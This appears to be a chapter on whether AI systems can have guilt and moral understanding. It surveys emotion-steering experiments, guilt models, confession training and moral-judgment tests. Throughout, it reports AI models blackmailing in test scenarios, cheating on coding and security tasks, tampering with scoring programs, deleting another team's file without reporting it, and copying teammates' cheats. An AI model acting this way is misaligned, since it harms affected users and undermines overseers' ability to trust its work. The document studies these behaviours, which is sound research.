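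The biggest difference is why the explanation works. "He's crying because you took his truck" gives Nadia a reason to stop only because she already minds his crying. A bully could treat the same words as useful information. Developers don't have to rely on a model minding anything, because fine-tuning makes both the explanation and the good conduct more likely. A model may have internal patterns that affect its behavior in some of the ways distress does, but these methods were not designed to use them.

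Descriptions alone can change what a model does, even in a situation they never mention. Kutasov and colleagues got a large fall in blackmail from documents and stories followed only by general conversations. This suggests that reasons can do more than tell a model how far to extend the behaviour it learns from examples. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, however, documents and examples worked much better together than either did alone.

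The most likely reason is that a model tends to continue a text in character. If it was trained on a lot of text about an honest AI called Claude, and takes itself to be Claude, it will tend to act honestly. This tendency may play part of the role that sympathy plays for Nadia, connecting what the model has learned to what it does. It would also explain some of the failures, such as Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaving more under another name, and models answering differently about "you" and about "Claude". Nadia would mind her brother's crying whatever anyone called her, but a model that behaves well because it takes itself to be Claude may stop when the situation suggests it is someone else.

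## Emotion-like states and built-in guilt in artificial agents

A language model can write that blackmail is wrong and then threaten someone. If a person did this without remorse, many people would suspect psychopathy. Headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths" have popularized the comparison. Nerantzi (2025) takes the comparison seriously in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* and asks what it implies about blame and punishment.

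### The comparison with psychopaths

Nerantzi compares a successful psychopath, who is callous and manipulative but plans well and may succeed in finance, with an artificial agent designed to reach its goal by the most effective means. She argues that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and are good at working out how to achieve their goals. For example, such an agent will blackmail its opponent if that is the surest way to win a chess game. Both can also imitate emotions. Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A customer-service chatbot that detects anger and replies soothingly has learned about anger in a similar way.

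Nerantzi grants that psychopaths and AI systems differ greatly. Psychopaths are conscious, feel pain and can choose their own goals, whereas people set an AI system's goals, and there is too little evidence to conclude that any such system is conscious. They therefore lack guilt for different reasons. A psychopath is the kind of being that could feel guilty, but on her view a machine that feels nothing could not.

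Nerantzi's main conclusion is that a lack of moral emotions should count the same way for psychopaths and machines. Courts hold psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can reason about it. Most writers on AI deny that machines can be responsible, partly because machines lack moral emotions. If this lack is a good reason to exempt machines, it should also count in favour of exempting psychopaths. Otherwise, a lack of guilt can't by itself exempt a machine. Nerantzi doesn't choose between these positions, and she accepts that there may be other reasons to treat machines differently, such as their inability to suffer when punished.

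Some of her evidence fits poorly with the comparison. To show that emotions matter, she describes Elliott, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. After a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobe, Elliott became emotionally numb and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. If people need emotion even for that, it is odd that an agent with no emotion should calculate so well. Perhaps machines don't need what Elliott lost, or have something else that does the same job.

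### Patterns for emotions in a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers made a list of 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. The stories could not name the emotion or use a synonym, so a character's guilt had to show in what she did, thought or said. The researchers then calculated a pattern for each emotion:

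*pattern for guilt = average activations in the guilt stories − average activations across all the emotions*

The researchers also removed parts of the patterns that varied in unemotional text. The 171 words include "guilty", "resentful" and "indignant", so each of the responses to ill will that Strawson described has a pattern.

The patterns track more than vocabulary. The guilt pattern makes words such as "conscience" and "blamed" more likely. Another check varied only the dose in a user's message saying he had taken a painkiller, and the terror pattern was stronger when the dose was dangerous.

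So far, this shows only that the model represents emotions, as a novelist must to write about them. To find out whether the patterns also affect what the model does, the researchers used steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations while the model is writing:

*new activations = old activations + strength × pattern*

A negative strength suppresses the pattern. The researchers tried this on a variant of the blackmail test involving Kyle, using an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised the test.

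| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The "desperate" pattern also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the pattern (a steering strength of −0.1) and about 70% of the time when they amplified it (+0.1). Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time on one of these tasks. When steering towards desperation made it cheat on that task, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

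When steered away from calm, the model wrote in capitals that it had to choose between blackmail and death, which sounds more like a person panicking than a cold, calculating psychopath. Suppressing the "nervous" pattern produced behavior closer to Nerantzi's comparison. The model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations, whereas the unsteered model usually showed some concern even when it did blackmail. This recalls the idea that fearful children develop a conscience more easily. But nervousness isn't guilt, and suppressing it may just make the model less hesitant about everything.

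Sofroniew and colleagues report no result for steering with guilt in their discussion of blackmail and cheating. Such a test could show whether a stronger guilt pattern makes a model hold back from cheating or put things right afterward. Stronger guilt might do neither, since many guilty characters in fiction lie to cover up what they did.

### Whose emotion it is

The patterns differ from human guilt. When Nadia feels guilty about her brother, the feeling is about what she did, and it may last until bedtime. The model's patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same pattern serves for Claude, the user or a character in a story. The model does represent the current speaker's emotion differently from the other speaker's, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no representation reserved for Claude. They also found no lasting emotional state, although their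 methods could have missed one, and a model can look back at earlier text when needed.

Training after the first stage strengthened the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" patterns and weakened the "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" ones. The changes were very similar for neutral and troubling questions (a correlation of 0.90), so they look like a general change of mood rather than something the model learned about wrongdoing. A better candidate for a moral response is the "angry" pattern, which became active when someone asked for help getting more money out of young, poorer players of a gambling-like game. Since the harm would be to other people, anger at it would be indignation in Strawson's sense.

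Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. Nerantzi could still be right that no machine feels guilt. But she also wrote, a year earlier, that developers aim to give agents competence, not emotional states that drive their behaviour. A model can apparently acquire something that drives its behaviour as emotions do, even if nobody set out to build it.

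### Remorse in a story

Two other studies from 2026 bear on the comparison with psychopaths. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) studied how models respond to emotion in the person they are judging. They added an emotion to each of 4,678 situations that people disagree about. For example, buying a puppy from a breeder when shelters are full became "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

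Pleasant emotions mostly raised the ratings and unpleasant ones mostly lowered them, by more than a point in the most sensitive model but by about a quarter of a point or less in GPT-5.1. However, remorse, though unpleasant, made acts seem more acceptable, while relief made them seem less so. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models have learned to associate remorse with forgiveness.

If so, the models may have learned something true about remorse and applied it to the wrong question. Remorse can be a good reason to forgive someone or think better of them, but it doesn't make what they did more acceptable. If Joel takes Maya's sweets and is sorry, he has still taken them. People may make the same mistake. Saim and Jiang asked four people to rate 100 of the situations, and adding an unpleasant emotion raised their average rating from 3.82 to 4.07. Four raters are too few to show how people in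 general respond, and much of the increase came from one of them.

### Turning up callousness

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tried to make a model more like a psychopath. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, answer 140 items from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They then steered the model by strengthening the three internal features that differed most between the roles, which they describe as manipulation and control, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences.

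| Measure, from 1 to 5 | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoying others' distress | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Knowing what others feel | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Choosing harmful acts in new situations | 1.38 | 2.15 |

The model lost much more of its concern than of its ability to read people, which is the pattern researchers report in psychopathy. Berg and Lulla ran each condition only five times. Their effect sizes are very large (Cohen's *d* above 10 for harmful choices) mostly because a model's answers vary little between runs, and the actual change was less than one point. The empathy scores also come from a questionnaire for people, so they measure how the model describes itself.

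Berg and Lulla's conclusion that steering did not affect deception is also doubtful. On their main deception task, the model gave identical answers even when they instructed it to play a Machiavellian character, which suggests that the task doesn't measure deception well. Steering also made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, both of which most people would call deceptive.

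Suppressing the three features slightly raised the model's callousness, to 2.10, and increased the share of dilemmas in which it endorsed harm with little benefit from 20% to 40%. A model's concern for others apparently involves more than the absence of whatever makes it callous.

### Guilt as a rule

Engineers have also tried to build guilt on purpose. In *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed giving it to armed military robots. After each attack, the system compares the harm to civilians and their property with its estimate beforehand. If the harm was worse than expected, a number called guilt goes up. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of one class of weapon after another, and it can't go down again during the mission. At the top of the scale, the rule is simple:

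*if guilt > maximum guilt, then no lethal force*

This is a sensible safety device, and it copies one effect of guilt, which is to stop people from carrying on as before. But the number rises only when an attack does more harm than the robot expected. If the robot expected an attack to kill ten civilians and it killed ten, its guilt would not rise, although a soldier in the same position might never get over it.

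### Guilt as a cost

The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues have studied whether guilt could survive among agents that copy whoever is most successful. In their game, two agents repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's by a larger amount, *b*. Each agent does better in any one round by refusing, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. They model guilt as a count of the agent's own offences and a threshold. When the count reaches the threshold, the agent loses some of its payoff and may then start to help.

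In their first model, from 2017, agents who felt guilty whatever their partner did were easy to exploit, because they started helping while a partner without guilt went on taking. Cooperation emerged only when guilt was "social", meaning that agents did not feel guilty towards a partner who was harming them without guilt.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, added a price for finding out what the partner feels. Call this price *s*, the cost of guilt *g* and the number of rounds *n*. Agents with social guilt, who refuse at first and then feel guilty and start helping, have to compete with two kinds of agent who never help. They have the advantage over those who feel no guilt when

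*g + (n + 1)s < (n − 1)(b − c)*

and over those who feel guilty every time but never change when

*(n − 1)g − s > (n − 1)c*

Suppose that agents play ten rounds, and that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 2. If finding out what the partner feels takes 0.1 points, both conditions hold when guilt takes away between about 1.01 and 7.9 points. If finding out takes 0.5 points, the range shrinks to between about 1.06 and 3.5, and if it takes 1 point, no level of guilt meets both conditions. Guilt therefore has to take away more points than helping does, or an agent might as well refuse and feel guilty. But if guilt takes away too many, agents without guilt will do better.

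Even within this range, guilt may not last. Once nearly everyone has social guilt, agents can get higher payoffs by no longer checking what their partners feel. These trusting agents spread, and then agents without guilt exploit them. Guilt survived over a wider range of costs when each agent dealt only with a few neighbours, because agents prone to guilt formed clusters and mostly met each other. In some of these networks, even guilt that ignores the partner's feelings survived.

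*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) suggests that designers could build guilt into artificial agents so that the agents behave as people expect. The simulations show that a self-imposed penalty can support cooperation. But they also suggest that if customers choose whichever agent earns them the most, agents without guilt may spread among businesses much as they do in the game.

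"Guilt" in these models is only a number that the program subtracts from a score. Some researchers want to build machines with feelings. *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposes robots made of soft, vulnerable materials that would monitor their own condition and try to keep themselves intact. Nerantzi mentions researchers who think that a robot with emotions is possible in principle but still science fiction, and others who see no point in building one. A robot that looks after its own body might come to have something like fear, but it would also need to care about what happens to someone else to have something like guilt.

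### Owning up without guilt

Guilty people often confess, and OpenAI has tried to train models to confess directly. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a method for getting models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers gave GPT-5 ordinary reward training on various tasks, but a quarter of the time they trained it on a report about its own conduct instead.

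The reward for the report depends only on its honesty. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

Letting a model keep the reward it got by cheating can give it a reason to confess. Suppose that passing a task earns one point, whether or not the model cheated, and that an honest report earns another. A model that cheats and confesses gets two points, while one that cheats and denies it gets one. If confessing meant losing the point for the task, both would get one, and the model would gain nothing by confessing. But a model that fails honestly and says so also gets only one point, so letting cheats keep theirs makes cheating easier to detect without making it less attractive.

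Guilt, by contrast, makes the act itself unpleasant to think about, and confessing is often hard because the person may lose something by it. Like the loving child in Rawls's first stage, a model rewarded for confessing may admit to things nobody has noticed, but it needs no attachment to anyone to do so. Suppose Joel's teacher gave him a sticker whenever he owned up and let him keep whatever he had taken. She would soon learn a lot about what goes missing in her classroom and could prevent some of the thefts. Joel would have learned to tell her the truth, which is valuable, but he would have no new reason to leave other children's things alone.

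### Which parts of guilt these systems have

When Nadia feels guilty about taking her brother's truck, she notices that she has done something wrong, feels bad about it, wants to put it right and is less likely to do it again. The artificial systems have only some of these parts.

| System | Notices a fault | Pays a cost | Makes amends | Holds back later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin and Ulam's robot | Yes, if the harm exceeds its estimate | Loses weapons | No | Yes, automatically |
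| Guilt-prone agents in the game | Yes, by counting refusals | Yes | Not directly | Some do |
| Model trained to confess | Yes, if the training works | No, by design | No | Only if developers act on the report |

The games could include an apology to the victim, but Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled only self-punishment. The victim benefits if the guilty agent starts to help, but gets no compensation for the earlier refusal. Making amends is the part of guilt that these systems most clearly lack. It also best distinguishes guilt from regret, and toddlers do it when they try to mend a tower.

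The systems also represent very little of what makes something a fault. In the game, any refusal counts as an offence. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out accidental refusals, so their agents never need to distinguish them from deliberate ones. Arkin and Ulam's robot could register that it had done too much damage, but not that it owed anything to the people who lived there. A language model contains far more information about excuses and apologies than either. It can say who deserves an apology and why, and it has an internal pattern for guilt. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern becomes active because the model has wronged someone, or that it then leads the model to make amends.

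The parts of Nadia's guilt belong together because they all come from the thought that she hurt her brother. An engineer could connect a fault detector, a penalty and an apology in one program, but the result would be much more like guilt if the system apologised because of whom it had harmed and how, and responded differently when the harm was an accident or the victim wanted help instead of an apology.

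### Whether feeling is needed

Whether a machine could have emotions without feeling them depends partly on what an emotion is. Nerantzi describes fear of a bear as having several parts: you judge that the bear is dangerous, your heart beats faster, it feels unpleasant, your face changes, you want to run, and your attention narrows. A language model has no heart, and nobody knows whether it feels anything, but it can represent danger, express alarm and act differently as a result. If an emotion requires all of these parts, a language model has no emotions. But the ancient Stoics identified emotions with judgments, and some modern philosophers also define emotions without reference to how they feel. On these views, a machine might have emotions without any inner experience.

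Which parts of an emotion a moral learner needs matters more than how we define emotion. Nerantzi sets out the case that feeling is necessary. She writes that one must have felt pain to understand what it is to harm someone. On this view, a being that has never felt pain can't share a victim's distress, and it won't hold back from harm to avoid feeling guilty. It may predict that a blow will make someone cry, but it can't treat the victim's interests as reasons that guide its actions.

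This argument has some merit. The rapist whom Hare interviewed didn't see why fear was bad for his victims, and he understood much less as a result. But the argument is about pain and fear, and someone could know both without ever having felt guilt. It also works better for some wrongs than others. A person who secretly reads a friend's diary may cause no pain, and you don't need to know what pain is like to see that the diary was private.

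Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a sense of justice, at least, doesn't require feeling. In his later work, Rawls described a sense of justice as the ability to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them, not just in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a machine without feelings could clearly understand and apply such principles. Acting from them seems harder, because it sounds as if it depends on what someone feels.

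Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls needed reliability. He wanted to exclude people who obey only while it suits them and would cheat if they became powerful enough. A machine that always kept to the principles, even when it would gain by breaking them, would not be like that. It would also be easier to test than a person, since researchers can put the same system in thousands of situations. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't claim that any current system has a sense of justice, only that a lack of feeling wouldn't rule one out.

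Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on Rawls's later *Political Liberalism*, and they expect that parts of their argument would fail for *A Theory of Justice*, where he tied the sense of justice to love, trust and guilt. Reliability is also too weak a test of a machine's commitment to principles. They suggest that this commitment might come partly from a filter that blocks any forbidden act the machine proposes. But a thief in a locked cell reliably doesn't steal, and nobody would say that he acts from a principle, because the principle isn't what stops him. They also suggest a better test, which is to look inside a model to see whether the principles are really what moves it. If they are, it is hard to say what guilt would add to its sense of justice.

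The steering experiments can't settle this dispute, but they show that an internal state can push a model towards or away from blackmail whether or not the model feels anything. A machine's lack of feeling is therefore a poor reason to think that nothing inside it could move it to act well. It may be a better reason to think that the machine doesn't fully understand what it does to a person who is frightened or in pain. Punishment is also hard to justify as deserved suffering if the machine feels nothing, because it then can't suffer. We could still demand that it explain itself and put things right.

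## Testing whether a language model understands a moral rule or repeats it

If asked whether a boy who kicks over a girl's tower should apologise, a current chatbot will answer yes, explain why, and probably suggest that he help her rebuild it. Joel could not do as well at four. But the chatbot's training data includes many apologies and advice columns, along with the questions psychologists use to test moral judgment and long discussions of the answers. The chatbot may understand the rule, but its correct answers don't show that it does, just as a high mark doesn't show that a pupil understands a subject if he saw the exam paper in advance.

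Language models often answer moral questions very well. Many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column, according to UAB Reporter (2026). Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models answer moral questions more sensibly than most people would. Both could be true of a model that only repeats what sensible people say, so we have to test what else it can do. Joel would have shown that he was only repeating moral rules if he had struggled with new cases, reasons, excuses or repair, or had behaved differently when nobody was watching.

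### Performance and competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know of their language from how they use it. Speakers can make slips despite knowing the grammar, but the worry about models is that they understand less than their answers suggest.

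A model may be reasoning about a case or only reproducing patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this worry the facsimile problem, and propose asking models questions they cannot have seen, designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Moral evaluations*, a set of class slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two such cases. In both, an infertile man's father agrees to help the man's wife have a child. In the first, he insists on having sex with her and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Either way, the husband will be half-brother to the child he brings up. A model that condemned both as incest would be reacting to a resemblance and missing the deceit in the first.

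The paper also proposes changing details of each case, some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers.

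Haas and colleagues suggest that each culture may need its own evaluations, because moral standards differ between cultures and they don't think a clever test can solve that problem. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

### Which changes alter a verdict

The largest test of this kind used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had one model rewrite them in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that each kept the central conflict of the original. In a smaller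 test, the researchers changed the instructions but not the posts.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the post again) | 8.3% | No |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 6.9% | No |
| The narrator asks "Am I at fault?" without the forum's slang | 21.3% | No |
| The story is in the third person | 27.3% | Hardly |
| The narrator admits having reacted like this before | 12.1% | Possibly |
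| The narrator says the other person often does this | 10.6% | Possibly |
| The narrator says most people blame them | 11.6% | A little |
| The narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% | No |
| The model must explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% | No |
| The instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% | No |

The models were robust to trivial details, which changed no more verdicts than asking again did. But retelling the story in the third person changed more than twice as many verdicts as adding a new fact about someone's past behaviour. If a model judged by the relevant considerations, the new fact should change more verdicts than the retelling, although one sentence about the past is weak evidence and need not change many.

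Some of the effect of retelling may be reasonable, because we tend to discount what people say in their own defence, and a third-person account sounds more neutral. The models also received different instructions for each way of telling the story, which could have caused some of the changes. The effect of moving identical instructions to another place is harder to justify.

Verdicts changed most often when the model had first blamed nobody or everybody, which are cases where thoughtful people would hesitate too. Changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of verdicts from models that reason at length before answering. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

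When models received the post without a request for a judgment, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. This could be tact more than inconsistency, because people are also gentler with a friend who tells them about a quarrel than they would be on a jury.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

In one post, the narrator tries to nudge an anxious girlfriend away from drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator, and Claude 3.7 called the behaviour paternalistic. That criticism is sensible, but it applies equally to the first version, because the nudging was the same in both. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' explanations tend to justify whatever verdict they have reached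 and do not reliably show how they reached it.

Other researchers grade the models' reasoning. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgment, and notice when they needed more information. The models generally did better than people without training in philosophy on standard cases, but several did worse than those people on new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. We would expect this if the models relied partly on stories in which the author has already picked out what matters.

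*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a much more optimistic picture of the models than earlier work. In RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), twelve leading models had to set out the steps from a moral principle to a verdict. Their scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the trouble came from the required format and the way the task was framed, so models with low scores may still have followed the argument.

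Researchers often use another language model to grade a model's answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to having students mark each other's homework, since we would first need to know that the grading model was morally sensitive. The paper proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after the case is changed in ways that should not matter. This test doesn't require an answer key, but a model could pass it by making the same mistake every time.

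### Excuses and motives

To judge an excuse, you need some idea of what the person was trying to do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied how models judge motives in a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In different versions he keeps quiet, reports it within the clinic, goes to the authorities or tells the press. Models in an earlier study had ranked his character across these versions in the same order as people did. But the models attributed his actions more to duty and concern for others than people did, and less to self-interest or a wish to harm his colleague.

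The new study found broadly the same pattern in a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, and in four recent Claude models. The pattern was especially clear when Gemma answered in its own words about a similar case in an insurance company. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, between 55% and 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

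Wu and Shi also wanted to know whether Gemma detected malice and kept quiet about it. They trained a simple detector for each motive on the model's internal activations, using short texts that stated why someone had acted. They then put the detector's reading and the model's own rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer goes to the authorities:

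| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The small differences for the last two motives could be due to chance, so the model's answers do not seem to leave out a suspicion of malice that exists inside it. But they mention considerably more virtue than the detectors find there. This resembles parroting, as when someone praises a whistleblower's sense of duty because people usually say that about whistleblowers.

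However, the detectors can miss information that affects the model's ratings. When the two doctors were rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest was 0.50 higher, but the internal reading was only 0.03 higher. The extra virtue in the ratings might therefore come partly from information that the detectors missed.

The human ratings don't establish Dr Bauer's real motives either, since he is fictional and people may be too suspicious. The grudge experiment is encouraging because the model's judgment of a motive changes in response to a relevant fact and changes little in response to an irrelevant one. Still, a judge who considers spite only after someone mentions a grudge will be easy to fool with a good excuse.

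### A question about permission

Neither of these two studies asked whether an authority could make the act right, which is the central question in the moral/conventional task. We would learn little from giving a model the usual version, because the questions about hitting and talking in class have been in print for decades, along with their answers. A more useful test would use unfamiliar cases and change one fact at a time.

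Suppose a climbing club requires a blue ribbon on certain ropes, and Ana puts one of these ropes away without its ribbon. The club's president says this is fine.

| What the story adds | Does the president's permission make it all right? |
|---|---|
| The ribbon is only decoration | Yes |
| The ribbon marks ropes too worn to hold a climber | No, the next climber could fall |
| The same, but the ribbon should be green | No |
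| The same, but Ana has cut the rope into short pieces for practising knots | Yes |

Another question could describe an act that resembles hitting but isn't morally wrong. The members greet each other with a thump on the helmet, which they all enjoy, but the club forbids it because of the noise, so the president can change the rule. A model that sorts cases by topic will tend to classify every thump as an assault and everything involving a climbing rope as dangerous.

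The same story can also test whether a model understands excuses and repair. If someone had swapped the labels on the ropes, Ana would have a good excuse. If she remembers the ribbon at midnight, she should warn whoever is climbing in the morning. Just apologizing to the president would not be enough. Researchers would need many such stories, because a model could get one right by luck. They would also have to keep the stories private so that later models did not learn the answers.

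### Owning up and putting things right

Most studies of models' moral judgment have them judge other people's wrongs, but tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, can show how a model responds to its own. Britain's AI Security Institute checked whether models broke the rules unprompted during tests of their computer-security skills. All five models cheated, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The same models would presumably condemn a student who did something similar.

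Tests should examine whether an agent repairs the harm it causes as well as whether it admits fault. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A good test of repair would give the agent a chance to restore the file and check whether it did so unprompted. It would also record whom the agent told. Like the younger Joel, who thought an apology should go to the teacher, an agent might report the mistake to the user who set the task but not to the team that lost its file.

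### What models do

The example of the deleted file comes from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its results in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Faisal reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The margins of error are wide, but far too narrow to explain this range.

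These models can probably all explain why cheating is wrong, so we could not have used their explanations to tell which ones cheat. Sometimes a model's actions contradict its statements within a single task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

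A low score does not show how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Models sometimes recognise tests, and the published score does not separate out the runs in which the agent suspected one. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same task with and without a notice that someone will read the log. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that cheating on security tasks fell sharply but did not stop when the instructions forbade it and warned that cheaters would fail.

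Agents' conduct also depends heavily on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if that cheat had been accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

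A child who sees an adult disapprove of something has evidence that it is wrong. These agents seem to have learned more from the behaviour they were shown than from the disapproval of it. Children copy bad behaviour too, but a child who watched a classmate get caught copying answers, and understood why copying is unfair, would at least have a reason not to do it.

### When trained behaviour counts as moral

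An agent trained by reward might never cheat. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when we may call such behaviour moral.

1. To call an act right or wrong, we need a standard to judge it by.
2. In a reward-trained agent, the reward function, which gives each act a score, supplies the standard.
3. An ordinary reward function measures success at a task, or the agent's own interest, and morality is a different standard.
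4. So the agent's behaviour counts as moral only if there is a separate moral reward function and the behaviour belongs to a strategy that does best by it.

One example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player learns from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The scores it learns mix the aims of the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik, who discuss the example, find no principled basis for calling its restraint moral. The same objection would apply to Joel, whose guilt was only subtracted from the value of the sweets, and to a language model trained on a single score that combined usefulness with good conduct.

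They prefer systems with several moral scores, which can represent different reasons for an act. But the system they discuss ranks its values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

Knoks and Slavkovik's criterion is a useful demand on designers, who should be able to say which standard they are training for. It seems too strict as a test of moral behaviour, because we call people honest without knowing whether they assess honesty separately from self-interest. It also seems too lenient, because a separate moral score could be absurd. In another of their examples, an agent is unsure whether morality requires baking a cake for three people or killing them, and in one possible state killing earns the higher moral score. Knoks and Slavkovik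 call this moral theory very odd, but their criterion still allows us to call the killing moral by that standard.

The idea of a fitting response helps explain what it means to understand a moral rule. Someone who gives to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who gives the same amount to look good does not. The reward for giving could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to change the facts and see whether the giving stops.

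### People fail these tests too

People change their moral judgments when the wording changes, invent reasons afterwards, and cheat even when they sincerely condemn cheating. Wu and Shi cite research in which small rewordings affected people's judgments far more than models'. A student in Moore and Gottlieb's class asked whether humans could meet the standard of proof for moral competence that researchers set for models. Many of us probably couldn't. Since most adults are inconsistent too, inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model is only repeating a moral rule.

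This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency, and to give people and models the same questions, as Kilov and colleagues did. But the same answer can be better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person than from a model. A five-year-old who says that the girl with the broken tower may stay angry after an apology has probably never read anything on the subject, so the child probably worked it out from what she knows of people. A model's training data may contain the same remark many times. Testing a model therefore requires harder and less familiar questions, even if we mean the same thing by "understanding" in both cases.

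The objection is strongest against evidence from conduct. A student can cheat while knowing what cheating is, and a model that cheats in half its runs might understand the rule just as well. Its answers about ropes and ribbons would be better evidence of its understanding than its score on Gray Swan's tests.
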